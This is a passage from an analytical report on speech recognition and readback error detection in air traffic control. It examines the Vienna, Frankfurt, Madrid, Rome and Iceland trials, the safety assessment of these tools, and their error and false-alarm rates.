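The controllers' own reports were less clear-cut. In heavy traffic, they rated their workload at 2.9 on a five-point scale with the tool and 3.3 without it, but in medium traffic the ratings hardly differed. On a longer questionnaire, they rated effort and physical demand about 0.8 points out of 10 lower with the tool, and reported no clear change in time pressure or frustration. Another questionnaire, on mental workload, showed an improvement in heavy traffic and a slight worsening in medium traffic that could easily be chance.

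Controllers also said that they trusted the system more with speech support, mainly in heavy traffic, and that they had a slightly better picture of the situation. Both are opinions. The researchers did not test what the controllers knew about the traffic, for instance by stopping a run and asking where each flight was going. Opinions of this kind can also miss real differences: in medium traffic, controllers tended to think they had done a little better without the tool, when their labels were in fact less accurate. (That question's scale ran in the opposite direction from the others, which may have confused some of them.)

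With only twelve people and dozens of questions, some differences will look significant by chance. The clicks and the side task are stronger evidence than any single rating that the tool reduces work.

### Frankfurt's apron

The same technology was tried at Frankfurt, where apron controllers direct aircraft between their stands and the taxiways. According to DLRmagazine's *How speech recognition software can improve air traffic control*, these controllers were due to start entering every spoken taxi clearance by mouse or keyboard in 2024. The change was meant to improve safety, but in the worst case the extra work could have reduced the number of takeoffs and landings.

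A German research project called STARFiSH therefore connected a speech recogniser to TowerPad, a commercial system that tracks aircraft on the ground and plans their taxi routes. Fourteen apron controllers tried it in Frankfurt's training simulator in the summer of 2022. *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues, 2023) reports a command recognition rate of 91.8%, almost the same as Vienna's. Data from the ground system accounted for more than 15 percentage points of that rate.

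One example shows how much the ground system contributes. A controller tells Lufthansa 422 to continue "behind opposite air france three twenty one". The last three words are the aircraft type, an Airbus A321, and the controller does not give the French flight's callsign. The ground system searches for an Air France A321 coming the other way, finds the callsign AFR2AD, and draws a symbol on the screen to show that the Lufthansa flight must wait for the French one. The result is still correct if the recogniser writes "four to two" for 422 and misspells "france".

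Frankfurt's design handles recognition errors differently from Vienna's. Once a command passes the plausibility checks, the ground system acts on it immediately and highlights the flight. The controller steps in only if something is wrong. An undo button reverses certain commands that may need quick correction, such as a handover to the wrong controller.

The project also planned to require the controller's approval before a command took effect if a software error in that command could endanger an aircraft. Requiring approval for every command would have brought back much of the work the tool was supposed to remove. To identify the dangerous commands, a team of experts scored each possible failure for its severity, likelihood and the chance that someone would notice it in time, then combined the scores into a single risk number.

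This principle seems safer than Vienna's timer, because a controller's silence would not count as approval where a mistake could do the most harm. Its practical benefit is less certain. Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues concluded that Frankfurt's system did not need to separate good recognitions from bad ones after all. The simulated ground system also gave no hazard warnings, since the researchers wanted it to resemble the one Frankfurt's controllers already knew. The trial therefore could not show whether more complete data would lead to better warnings.

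SESAR JU, the partnership behind Europe's air traffic research programme, has announced that DLR licensed the technology to EML Speech Technology, a company in Heidelberg, and that Frankfurt's apron controllers are its first planned users. In the announcement, the director of DLR's flight guidance institute says the product "soon may become operational". The announcement gives no starting date and does not establish that anyone at Frankfurt uses the tool with real traffic. The error counts from Vienna and the recognition rates from Frankfurt both come from simulators, and Vienna's simulation left out departures and emergencies, which working controllers also handle.

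## The safety assessment of a speech recogniser for control centres

A safety assessment has to work out what each kind of error could lead to and how often it may happen, because error counts from a simulator don't show whether a control centre could safely tolerate the errors. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues did this for PJ.10-W2-96, the European research project that included the Vienna trial. The lead author works for Integra, a Danish consultancy, but some co-authors come from organisations that helped build the tools being assessed.

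The assessment follows a European method with two parts. The "success approach" estimates how much existing risk a tool removes when it works, for instance by entering clearances that a busy controller would have forgotten. The "failure approach" estimates how much new risk the tool adds when it fails. The paper applies the failure approach.

The assessment's evidence for the benefits comes from the trials, above all from the more complete labels and lower workload in Vienna. In *Safety and Workload Benefits of Automatic Speech Understanding for Radar Label Updates*, Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2024) put the saving there at more than a third of the time spent on labels, after counting the effort of checking the tool's output. The assessment doesn't measure the risk removed and the risk added on the same scale, so it can't show by itself which is larger.

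### Four uses and eight hazards

The assessment covered four uses of speech recognition:

1. Highlighting the flight whose pilot is speaking.
2. Highlighting the flight that the controller is speaking to.
3. Listing the controller's commands in a separate window.
4. Filling in the radar label, as in Vienna.

For each use, the assessors drew a diagram of the messages between pilot, controller and software. They went through the diagrams step by step with experts and identified eight hazards. Three controllers, the tool's designers and safety experts then met in a workshop to judge how severe each hazard could be.

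| Hazard | Uses | Effect the workshop expected | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The output arrives late | 3, 4 | The controller keeps watching one flight until the entry appears | Switch the tool off |
| 2. A pilot calls and no flight lights up | 1 | The controller has to search the screen for the caller | Same as working without the tool |
| 3. The controller calls and no flight lights up | 2 | Negligible, as the controller is already looking at the flight | Same as working without the tool |
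| 4. A pilot calls and the wrong flight lights up | 1 | The controller may give the clearance to the wrong flight | Readback, the planning controller, and no highlight when the software is unsure |
| 5. The controller calls and the wrong flight lights up | 2 | Negligible, for the same reason as hazard 3 | No highlight when the software is unsure |
| 6. The tool misses a command | 3, 4 | The controller enters it by hand | Manual entry |
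| 7. The tool shows a wrong command, or one that nobody gave | 3, 4 | The controller has to notice and correct it | Manual correction |
| 8. A command appears against the wrong flight | All | The pilot still follows the spoken clearance, but a label is wrong | Alerts that compare flight paths with labels |

The workshop rated all eight hazards as having "no immediate effect on safety", the lowest of the scheme's five severity classes. The four higher classes, from accidents down to significant incidents, have numerical limits, but the lowest has none. The assessment therefore contains no numerical safety objective for the tool, and its conclusion depends on the workshop's judgement.

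The argument for that judgement is that the tool's failures create situations controllers already deal with, such as a wrong value in a label, and that existing alerts keep those situations from getting worse. For label entries, one strong point in the argument's favour is that the aircraft does what the controller said, whatever the label shows.

The argument is much weaker for hazard 4. Suppose one pilot asks to descend, the software highlights a different flight, and the controller clears that second flight to descend. Its pilot reads the clearance back correctly, so checking the readback doesn't reveal the error. Either crew might query the call, but neither is certain to. The assessors compared this with today's mistake of entering a clearance in the wrong label, but that mistake doesn't make the wrong aircraft descend, because the right one still receives the instruction.

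The planning controller may not be there to help either. The Spanish trial simulated night-time sectors in which one person does both controllers' jobs. García, Albarrán and colleagues (2023), who describe the trial in *Automatic Flight Callsign Identification on a Controller Working Position*, took the danger more seriously. They wrote that a wrong highlight can mislead the controller, "which in turn may provoke an accident", and designed their tool around that possibility. If a hazard's severity depends on its worst credible effect, hazard 4 probably belongs in a class with a limit.

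Two other entries are doubtful. For hazard 5, the workshop participants called the effect negligible, but according to an appendix to the same paper, the controller may become confused and give a clearance to the wrongly highlighted aircraft. For hazard 7, the participants described only what happens when the controller notices the wrong command, but in Vienna, controllers left about half of the tool's failures uncorrected.

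### Causes and requirements

The assessors looked for causes in two directions. Working from the top down, they started with each hazard and used a fault tree, a diagram that branches from an unwanted event to everything that could cause it. A wrong highlight, for example, can occur because the pilot says the callsign unclearly or because the software matches a clearly spoken callsign to another flight.

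They worked from the bottom up, asking what would happen if each part of the software failed. This can reveal a single fault that causes several hazards at once. The clearest candidate is the component that predicts likely commands from radar and flight plans. If its data stop arriving, recognition of both callsigns and commands gets worse, as it did when the Vienna researchers reran their recordings without the callsign list.

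The bottom-up analysis lists only two failures of the recogniser itself, receiving no sound and producing no text, after which the controller enters the command by hand. It omits the more troublesome failure of a trained model, which is producing fluent, plausible text that is wrong. The fault trees include this as a cause of hazard 7, but nobody traced it back to anything in the model or its training data.

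Since no safety objective applied, the assessors derived their requirements from what controllers would find workable. The main ones are:

- The tool should recognise more than 85% of controllers' commands and get fewer than 2.5% wrong. For pilots, the figures are 75% and 5%.
- It should pass on a recognised callsign within one second of the end of the controller's transmission, and the rest of the output within two seconds in 99.9% of cases.
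- It must not highlight a callsign when its confidence is too low.
- Controllers must be able to correct or reject a proposed value and to switch the tool off.
- Recognition rates should not differ significantly between the command types that controllers often use.

Vienna's command error rate of 2.4% narrowly met the limit. With about 12,600 commands, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 2.1% to 2.7%, and the true uncertainty is wider because all the commands came from only twelve speakers. The requirements also limit how many errors the recogniser may make but don't specify how many of them the controller must catch, so a display that made wrong values easy to overlook could still meet every numerical requirement.

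The project's results did not meet the requirement for similar rates across command types. According to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *D4.1.120-PJ.10-W2-96 ASR TRL6 CONTEXTUAL NOTE* (2023), reviewers decided that the project's limit of 2.5 percentage points was too strict, because a wrong number is more serious than a missed instruction to fly direct to a waypoint. Their reasoning is sensible, but it also weakens the case for the 2.5% error limit, which counts a wrong flight level and a wrong waypoint equally.

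### Missing callsigns in Madrid, wrong ones in Vienna

The project tested two approaches to recognising callsigns. ENAIRE, Spain's air traffic control provider, and its partners wanted the software to get almost no callsigns wrong, even if it recognised only 50% to 85% of all callsigns. DLR and Austro Control aimed for more than 97% recognition with fewer than 1% wrong.

The Spanish software put a flashing white circle around a flight for five seconds if it had recognised every letter and digit of the callsign and the flight was on the controller's current list. In November 2021, two controllers with more than ten years' experience tried it in a simulation of airspace around Madrid. They worked six runs over two days, four with the tool and two without. To make up for the small sample, the researchers also ran the software on 449 recordings of real Spanish radio traffic from 2019.

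| Callsigns recognised | Controllers' speech | Pilots' speech |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 84% | 67% |
| Real recordings | 87% | 49% |

Pilots' speech was harder to recognise on the real recordings because the radio signal was worse and the accents more varied. The simulated pilots were all Spanish, while the real recordings included pilots from airlines from 18 countries.

The software never highlighted a wrong flight in about 1,850 spoken callsigns. That is a good result, but a tool with a true error rate of one in 600 would still have about a 5% chance of making no such errors in the same test. In a busy sector with an assumed 100 callsigns an hour, that rate would mean a wrong highlight about every six hours.

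Caution also made the software less useful. It recognised the type of command 89% of the time, but got the callsign and the complete command right only 60% of the time. A Spanish controller using it to fill in labels would have had to enter two commands in five by hand. The circle also took about three seconds to appear when the callsign came at the start of a call, as it usually does.

Both controllers said they would accept an occasional wrong highlight in return for more correct ones. They had experienced the benefit during the trial but had never seen a wrong highlight, so they could only imagine the harm. Their workload ratings fell from 9.1 to 7.9 out of 20, and their ratings of how well they understood the traffic rose from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 6, but two people are too few for either change to mean much.

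García and colleagues had also expected highlighting the flight a controller was addressing to improve safety, by confirming that it was the right one. The two controllers did not see it as a safety tool, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues nevertheless describe the same function as a safety check. A trial in Rome gives their view some support, because all six controllers thought a similar function could help prevent confusion between callsigns that sound alike.

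In Vienna, the software recognised 97.8% of controllers' callsigns, got 0.6% wrong and left 1.6% blank, compared with 84% correct, none wrong and 16% blank in the Madrid simulation. Accepting a few errors to reduce blanks, as in Vienna, suits label filling, because controllers have to fill in each blank by hand. Madrid's approach looks safer for highlighting pilots, because a blank only adds a few seconds of searching, while a wrong highlight can lead a controller to send a clearance to the wrong aircraft. The Vienna trial did not cover pilots' speech, so the project never showed that a tool could recognise nearly all pilots with very few errors.

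### From error rate to wrong entries per hour

A command error rate becomes a hazard frequency only when combined with how much the controller says and how many of the tool's errors the controller misses:

*commands per hour × command error rate × share of errors missed = undetected wrong entries per hour*

The Vienna trial supplies most of the numbers.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
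| Label commands per hour | 456 | Measured: 6,384 commands in 14 hours with the tool |
| Command error rate | 2.4% | Measured |
| Share of errors missed | 50% | Assumed: controllers left about half of all failures uncorrected, but they may miss wrong values more or less often than blanks |
| Undetected wrong entries per hour | 5.5 | Calculated |

The tool produces about eleven wrong commands an hour, and the controller misses about half of them, leaving about five wrong entries an hour. The extra values counted in Vienna's labels give a rough check on this estimate, at 4.9 an hour with the tool and 4.6 with the mouse alone. Although the rate is alarming, controllers already make about as many wrong entries when they enter everything by hand.

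Safety objectives are set per flight hour, so the result must be converted. The trial averaged 36 arrivals an hour. If each flight spent an assumed 15 minutes with the controller, nine flights would be on the frequency at a time, so each hour of the controller's work would cover nine flight hours. That gives about 0.6 undetected wrong entries per flight hour.

The workshop's rating sets no limit on that figure. If the workshop had rated the hazard one class higher, as a significant incident, the limit would have been 0.001 per flight hour, and the tool's rate would have been about 600 times the limit. The tool can meet that limit only if no more than one in 600 undetected wrong entries leads to a significant incident. For serious incidents, which the scheme limits to one in a million flight hours, the proportion must be no more than one in 600,000.

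Changing one number at a time shows what matters most.

| Case | Undetected wrong entries per hour |
|---|---|
| As in the trial | 5.5 |
| Half as many commands (assumed) | 2.7 |
| Error rate of 1.7%, from a later rerun of the same recordings | 3.9 |
| Error rate of 0.3%, as with perfect transcripts | 0.7 |
| Error rate of 22.1%, as without the callsign list | 50 |
| Controllers miss 10% of errors (assumed) | 1.1 |
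| Controllers miss 90% of errors (assumed) | 9.8 |

The error rate has the widest range of any term in the formula, and the callsign list affects it most. At 50 undetected errors an hour, controllers would see that something was wrong and switch the tool off. They would be less likely to notice a list that lacked only one or two flights. García and colleagues mention that the list on a controller's screen can omit flights diverted at short notice because of weather.

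Even with a 0.3% error rate and controllers who miss only a tenth of the errors, the best case for each, the tool would be about 15 times over the limit for significant incidents. The formula therefore leaves out the most important factor, which is the share of undetected wrong entries that still cause trouble after the pilot has followed the spoken clearance and other alerts have had a chance to work. That share may well be tiny, but the project did not measure it.

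Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues did not expect the recognition rate to rise soon from 92.5% to 95% or 99.9%. They argue that researchers should stop pursuing that increase and instead draw controllers' attention to labels that may be wrong. They also suggest comparing labels with data the aircraft transmits. The arithmetic supports these suggestions but does not justify neglecting accuracy, since cutting the error rate to 0.3% would help slightly more than having controllers catch 90% of errors.

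### Was the tool ready for industry?

The paper concludes that speech recognition "does not increase safety risks" and is ready for industrialisation. DLR's *Safe use of automatic radiotelephony understanding in air traffic control* (2023) repeated the safety finding.

European research projects grade a technology's maturity from 1 to 9, and this project aimed for level 6, a demonstration in a realistic environment. In June 2023, less than five months before the paper appeared, the project's reviewers at the SESAR Joint Undertaking recorded that recognising controllers' commands had reached level 6 but highlighting callsigns had not. Two of the four uses in the safety assessment therefore had not yet reached the project's target.

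The paper also draws on only two of the project's four trials. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *D4.1.100-PJ.10-W2-96 ASR-TRL6 TVALR* (2023), the project's validation report, covers all four and includes a safety criterion that the tool's information be accurate enough for controllers to do their work. The trials in Vienna and Oslo met this criterion, but those in Madrid and Rome did not. The overall verdict was still "partly" achieved, because that grade required only one successful trial.

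In Rome, six controllers handled simulated Bulgarian traffic using a tool made by Leonardo. It recognised about 78% of callsigns, and some controllers said it worked poorly unless they spoke slowly and steadily. Two controllers agreed that the tool did not increase the potential for human error, one disagreed and three were neutral. The report's summary of all the trials nevertheless states that controllers "confirmed" there was no increase.

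The trials were also far too small to measure rare harm. Vienna's 14 hours with the tool, handling nine flights at a time, amount to about 126 flight hours. Even with no significant incidents in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one in 40 flight hours, about 24 times the limit. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 flight hours without an incident. The SESAR Joint Undertaking rated its confidence in the Spanish workload and awareness figures as low, and noted that the Vienna runs contained very few unusual situations.

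Nobody assessed the trained model itself. This matters because its accuracy differed between airlines in the Spanish recordings. When pilots spoke, the software recognised every callsign from Air Nostrum, a Spanish airline, but only 29% of those from Emirates and none from Aegean. These samples are small. The likely causes are too few examples of some airlines in the training data and pronunciations that developers had not foreseen. In the simulation, the software transcribed "Faroeline", the callsign of Atlantic Airways, as "flyer nine", and it usually transcribed "triple seven" as 37. A hazard analysis that uses the average recognition rate will understate the risk for the flights the model handles worst.

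In the Oslo trial, controllers used spoken commands to operate their displays. The only woman among them had lower recognition rates than most of the men, and her rates fell as the trial went on. One person's results prove little, but a developer would want to know whether the training data caused her lower rates.

The paper acknowledges most of these limits. According to it, the results may not carry over to live operations or other control centres, and each centre would need its own investigation. The study did not examine long-term use, and it covered noise, accents and radio interference only as far as they happened to occur in the trials. It left cyber security to local assessments and did not explicitly address whether the AI was trustworthy.

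They also warn that combining speech recognition with other safety tools, such as alerts for aircraft that leave their cleared path, may need a separate study of how the systems interact. This is a large exception because the workshop relied on those same alerts when it rated a command in the wrong label as harmless.

"Ready for industrialisation" can simply mean that manufacturers may start turning a prototype into a product. In that sense, the conclusion is reasonable for label filling, where the Vienna evidence is strongest and the tool left fewer errors than manual entry. The evidence does not support the broader claim of no added risk, least of all for highlighting the flight whose pilot is speaking.

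The authors expect the safety assessment to continue once a tool is in service, using operational data and incident reports. A control centre could easily log each value that a controller corrects. Errors that controllers miss would not appear in that log, so the centre would have to transcribe recordings by hand to count them, as the Vienna researchers did.

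## The readback error detector tested in Iceland

HAAWAII, the European project that collected British and Icelandic radio traffic, built a tool that checks what a pilot repeats, which none of the four uses in that safety assessment does. The project ran from June 2020 to November 2022 on a budget of €1.8 million. Its partners included DLR and two air traffic control providers, NATS in Britain and Isavia in Iceland.

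*Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2021) sets out two targets. The detector should find at least half of all readback errors, and no more than a tenth of its alerts should be false. On real Icelandic traffic, the detector easily met the first target but missed the second by a wide margin.

### Comparing commands instead of words

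The Speedbird exchange quoted earlier, in which a correct readback shares few words with the clearance, shows what the detector has to deal with.

| Item | Controller | Pilot | Meaning of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callsign | speed bird two zero zero zero | speed bird two thousand | BAW2000 |
| Speed | reduce one eight zero knots | one eighty | 180 knots |
| Condition | until DME four miles | to DME four | Until four miles from the beacon |
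| Next controller | contact tower | tower | Tower |
| Frequency | one one eight decimal seven zero zero | one eighteen seven | 118.700 |

The controller uses 26 words and the pilot 13, in a different order, so software that only compared words would raise a false alert. It could also miss a dangerous error. In another of the project's examples, a controller tells a flight to "turn left heading three two zero" and the pilot answers "turning right three two zero". Most of the words match, but the aircraft is about to turn the wrong way.

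HAAWAII's first method therefore converts both transmissions to commands and compares them using hand-written rules. The rules allow a pilot to change the order, drop the callsign, leave out a unit, or say "speed" where the controller said "reduce". A different number or a right turn in place of a left one counts as an error.

Some of these allowances were hard to settle. The project had agreed with the international controllers' federation that a missing "feet" or "knots" should count as an error. But in recordings from three control organisations, between 26% and 42% of pilots' transmissions left out the unit. The rule would have produced at least one alert a minute.

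The project also trained a neural network to extract the commands, using a million examples generated from templates. It did worse than the rules, getting 9.6% of commands wrong on Icelandic controllers' speech, against 4.3% for the rules, and 17.6% on pilots' speech, against 9.7%. Transcription errors explain only a small part of the gap on controllers' speech, since the network still got 8.1% of their commands wrong when given perfect transcripts.

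The network also sometimes invented commands. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues report "completely wrong or nonsensical outputs" for calls that should have been easy, but they don't say how often this happened. If the network adds a command to the controller's call, a readback check could treat the pilot's correct reply as incomplete. If it fills a gap in the pilot's reply with the value the controller gave, the check could miss a real error. The researchers used the hand-written rules for the detector.

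### Following each callsign through a conversation

The software keeps a current state for every callsign and updates it after each transmission, because an exchange can run longer than one call and one reply.

Suppose a Lufthansa pilot asks for flight level 380 and the controller clears the flight to 370. The callsign's state becomes "expecting readback". The pilot, perhaps expecting to hear the level requested, reads back 380, and the state changes to "readback error". If the controller repeats 370, the state becomes "corrected readback" and the warning goes away. If the controller does nothing, the software records a hearback error. If the pilot had not answered within a set time, such as 30 seconds, or had repeated only some of the commands, the state would have been "missing readback".

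The rules also cover a controller who confirms an incorrect readback. In one example, a pilot asks to fly direct to waypoint AKI, the controller clears the flight to AKC, and the pilot reads back AKI. The controller then says "roger alfa kilo india". The warning stays on, because a controller who was changing the clearance should have said "recleared".

A version with six states sorted 85% to 90% of exchanges correctly. It failed when the wrong aircraft answered, when a pilot said "say again", or when a pilot negotiated by asking whether another level was available. The researchers added more states for these cases, including one for a pilot who is waiting for an answer.

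### A classifier trained on manufactured errors

HAAWAII's second method uses a neural network to process the controller's and pilot's words together, without first extracting commands. The network classifies the readback as correct or as one of eight kinds of error, such as a wrong altitude or waypoint, and marks the words that conflict.

Such a network needs many examples of errors, and real ones are rare, so the researchers created artificial ones. They started with 37,441 transmissions that people had transcribed and paired each controller's call with the pilot's reply. They replaced the callsigns, levels, speeds and other values with blanks, then filled the blanks with new values. To create an error, they put a similar but different value in the pilot's reply. This gave them 129,000 pairs, 79,000 with an error.

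The network detected 98.1% of the errors in manufactured pairs held back from training, and only 1.6% of its alerts were false. On real Icelandic recordings, it detected 43% of the errors, and 78% of its alerts were false.

Detection dropped partly because about half of the real errors were missing readbacks, which the network had not learned to find. That doesn't explain the false alerts, but the network had also learned from clean transcripts in which 61% of the pairs contained an error. In operation it received a speech recogniser's imperfect output, and only about 4% of conversations contained an error. A high score on manufactured errors is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work on real traffic, which also matters for several newer detectors.

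In the combined detector, the rules run first. When they report a wrong readback, the network confirms or rejects the finding.

### Results on real traffic

The main test used 7.7 hours of speech from Isavia's operations room, with the silences removed. About 40 controllers spoke in the recordings, which date from July to September 2020. The researchers grouped 6,720 transmissions into 2,200 conversations and found 87 readback errors. They ran the detector on the recogniser's output and, for comparison, ran the rules on transcripts and commands that people had checked.

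| What the detector worked from | Errors found | False alerts | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect commands, rules | 84 | 19 | 97% | 18% |
| Perfect transcripts, rules | 82 | 113 | 94% | 58% |
| Recogniser, rules | 72 | 163 | 83% | 69% |
| Recogniser, neural network | 37 | 133 | 43% | 78% |
| Recogniser, both methods | 71 | 145 | 82% | 67% |

The first three rows show where the rules' 163 false alerts came from. The comparison caused 19, extracting commands from perfect transcripts added 94, and speech recognition errors added another 50. Extraction also made the detector miss two real errors, and recognition made it miss another ten. Better speech recognition would therefore mainly help the detector find more errors, while reducing false alerts depends more on extracting commands correctly.

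Extraction errors can make a correct readback look wrong. In one case, a controller told a flight to continue its climb and to cross the waypoint Rapax at 08:38 or later, and the pilot repeated both parts. The software missed the restriction in the controller's call and treated "rapax" in the pilot's reply as a condition on the climb, so the information it extracted from the two transmissions did not match.

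Some of these failures should be fixable. The researchers had no flight plans for the Icelandic flights, and a tenth of the callsigns that controllers used were missing from the surveillance data.

The 82% detection rate may be too high, because the researchers first used software to pick out possible errors and then classified them by hand. Any error the software missed at that stage would probably not be among the 87.

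### Results in the staged test

In May 2022, six Isavia controllers recorded 76 exchanges over two days, playing both controllers and pilots. They followed scripts based on real traffic, and 51 of the readbacks contained a deliberate error. The combined detector found 42 of these errors and raised six false alerts, for a detection rate of 82% and a false alarm rate of 13%.

The paper's abstract gives 80% and 11% for the same test. The counts support the higher figures, which the paper's conclusion also uses. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's summary of the project gives no counts, but reports that more than 66% of errors were detected, with a false alarm rate below 50%. It also mentions five controllers instead of six.

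The detector flagged a larger share of correct readbacks in the staged test (six of 25, or 24%) than of error-free conversations in the operational recordings (145 of about 2,113, or 7%). The staged result looks far better because a low share of the alerts were false, which happened only because two-thirds of the staged readbacks were wrong. If the detector had flagged 24% of the correct exchanges in the operational recordings, about 88% of its alerts would have been false.

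### How rarely a detector may be wrong

The earlier example of 1,000 exchanges with 20 errors showed the same effect, since a detector that judged 85% of them correctly still produced mostly false alerts. The calculation can also run backwards, from the share of alerts that should be right to the number of false alerts a detector can afford:

*false alerts allowed = real errors detected × share of alerts that may be false ÷ share that must be right*

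The detector may raise one false alert for each real error it finds if half its alerts must be right, but only one for every nine real errors if nine-tenths must be right.

| Alerts that must be right | 1,000 exchanges, 20 errors, 17 detected | Icelandic recordings, 71 errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 17 of 980 correct readbacks flagged (1.7%) | 71 of 2,113 (3.4%) |
| Nine-tenths | 2 of 980 (0.2%) | 8 of 2,113 (0.4%) |

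The Icelandic detector flagged 145. It would have to flag half as many for 50% of its alerts to be correct, and one-eighteenth as many to meet the project's target.

The project's 2021 paper calculates how accurate the software that extracts commands must therefore be. An error in either half of an exchange can produce a false mismatch, so the combined error rate is nearly the sum of the two. If the software got 0.6% of controllers' commands wrong, one of the best published results at the time, and an assumed 2% of pilots' commands, 62% of alerts would be false. To keep that share below 10%, it could get no more than about 0.2% of command pairs wrong. On the Icelandic recordings, the rules got 4.3% of controllers' commands and 9.7% of pilots' commands wrong. If those errors were independent, about 14% of pairs would contain at least one.

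Recognising every command matters much less. A system that recognised both the instruction and the readback in only half the exchanges could still meet both targets if it got 0.1% of pairs wrong. A readback detector should therefore give no output when its confidence is low, like Madrid's callsign tool. The paper suggests running several recognisers and alerting only when all of them extract the same commands. This would help only to the extent that the recognisers make different mistakes.

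### Which errors deserve an alert

These calculations assume that every textbook error is worth an alert, but Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues disagree. They distinguish between textbook errors, errors the controller should know about, and errors the controller should raise with the pilot. The tests measured only textbook errors. A pilot who reads back a wrong radio frequency will usually sort it out alone or call again, and a controller may accept a small difference in speed. A wrong flight level or a turn in the wrong direction may need immediate action.

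Of the 87 errors in the recordings, 51% were missing readbacks and 12% were wrong readbacks. Another 22%, about 19 cases, were errors the controller had not corrected. The paper doesn't report how many of those 19 the detector found, although they are the cases where it could have helped.

If the detector found uncorrected errors as often as the others, about 16 of its 216 alerts were potentially useful, in a little under eight hours of speech. In the project's display concept, a yellow light would appear at once and turn red only if the controller did not react within a few seconds. Controllers would then not see a red light for errors they had already corrected. The 145 false alerts would still turn red, since a controller has no reason to correct a good readback, so about nine in ten red lights would be false.

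The paper also compares the tool's 82% with the 50% to 63% of readback errors that approach and tower controllers caught in older studies. The Icelandic recordings come from en-route control, where controllers caught 90% in the same studies.

MITRE, an American research organisation that works for the FAA, had studied which readback differences controllers let pass. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) examined 150 conversations between ground controllers and pilots at New York's Kennedy airport. Pilots regularly left out "left" or "right" when repeating a taxi route, and controllers accepted "See ya" as acknowledgement of a change of frequency. Controllers asked for a correction in only three conversations. In one, a pilot twice read back runway 31 left as "one three left" before getting it right.

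From this, the researchers drafted a rule that the detector should alert only for differences that controllers would not tolerate, that pilots do not usually produce, and that are objectively unsafe. Ten retired controllers helped design the display. They wanted it to show the clearance and the readback with the difference highlighted, and to wait in case the controller was already correcting the error. They did not want it to suggest a correction, because that would take too much of the decision away from the controller.

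MITRE then simulated alerts for instructions to "hold short" of a runway, which controllers must always hear read back. Of 220 such instructions recorded at Kennedy, pilots had read back 199 completely. The software caught 19 of the other 21 and wrongly flagged 18 of the 199, so almost half of its alerts were false. It did not check callsigns, so it could not have detected a readback from the wrong aircraft.

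Chen and colleagues thought that even a perfect recogniser would alert too often under this rule, because one readback in ten was incomplete. In five of the nine cases where the pilot did not mention the instruction at all, the controller had already repeated it.

They also estimated how rarely these errors cause harm. Under their assumptions, American towers have one runway incursion, meaning an aircraft on a runway without permission, for every 163,000 uncorrected readback errors. A detector that caught every error would give 163,000 correct alerts for each incursion it prevented, plus false alerts. This is a strong reason to limit alerts to the most dangerous errors.

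Controllers broadly agree on which kinds of information matter most. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to lose or misunderstand each kind. The team used their answers to give altitudes, runways and callsigns a weight of 1, headings 0.8, and speeds and radio frequencies 0.4. A score that came close to zero whenever software got a heavily weighted item wrong correlated more closely with controllers' judgements (0.68) than the usual accuracy measure did (0.44).

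### Detectors built on language models

The latest detectors use large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, and need far fewer hand-written rules. Their published tests provide less evidence about operational use than HAAWAII's did.

In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with a small classifier. The classifier suggests a first answer, and the language model then works through the meaning of both transmissions, guided by similar examples. Together they correctly sorted 91% of 1,140 Chinese exchanges into five groups: correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard, or not a readback. The classifier alone sorted 87% correctly.

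The system was tested on transcripts made by trained controllers, so it faced no speech recognition errors. The researchers made the faulty readbacks by altering real, correct ones, and only 48% of the test exchanges were correct readbacks. If the system misjudged 9% of good readbacks and 9% of bad ones in traffic with 20 errors per 1,000 exchanges, about 83% of its alerts would be false. The paper reports a large advantage over rule-based methods, which scored about 26%, but those methods compared characters, whereas HAAWAII's rules compare commands.

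In *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, Chung (2026) worked from audio, using one language model to transcribe the recording, identify the speaker as pilot or controller, and mark the callsign, command and value. The model had a word error rate of 16.7% on real Czech radio traffic, after Chung excluded transmissions of fewer than four words. That exclusion matters for readbacks because a pilot may reply with only a number.

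In a separate test, the model marked every item correctly in only 21 of 56 transcripts. Chung attributes much of the shortfall to inconsistent reference labels, and some of the examples support this. The evidence for readback checking itself is two exchanges, one correct and one in which a pilot repeats flight level 110 as 130. The model judged both correctly, in an estimated 2.4 seconds each, but two cases are too few to estimate a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Chung also cites a 2024 study by Pilmannová and colleagues in which people judged 95.6% of readbacks correctly and an automated system 59.9%.

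Chang and colleagues tested language models on 1,000 constructed readbacks, 100 for each of ten types. They warn against using the results to estimate how often errors occur in live traffic or to judge whether a model is ready for deployment. Seven of the ten types are errors, so the set has the same imbalance as the staged Icelandic test.

Rajendram Bashyam, Blatt and Klakow (2023), in *Enabling Noisy Label Usage for Out-of-Airspace Data in Read-Back Error Detection*, warn that models trained on one or a few airspaces might fail in a new one. DLR had this problem when it used its Vienna speech recogniser in a simulation of en-route traffic over northern Germany, described by Helmke, Shetty and colleagues in *Supporting Simulation Pilots by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*. In the first trials, the software recognised 68% of all commands but only 11.5% of instructions to fly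 direct to a waypoint, because the local names were new to it. A readback detector with the same weakness could not check those clearances.

None of these studies gave alerts to controllers handling real traffic. Deng and colleagues credit HAAWAII with "en-route deployment at operational scale", but the project analysed recordings after the event. Ryan's list of AI uses for American contract towers does not include live readback alerts. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues wanted simulations with working controllers next, once it was decided which errors to show them. They wrote that these simulations were needed to find out whether a false alarm rate of 67% rules out using the tool.

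## Studies of controllers working with faulty alerts

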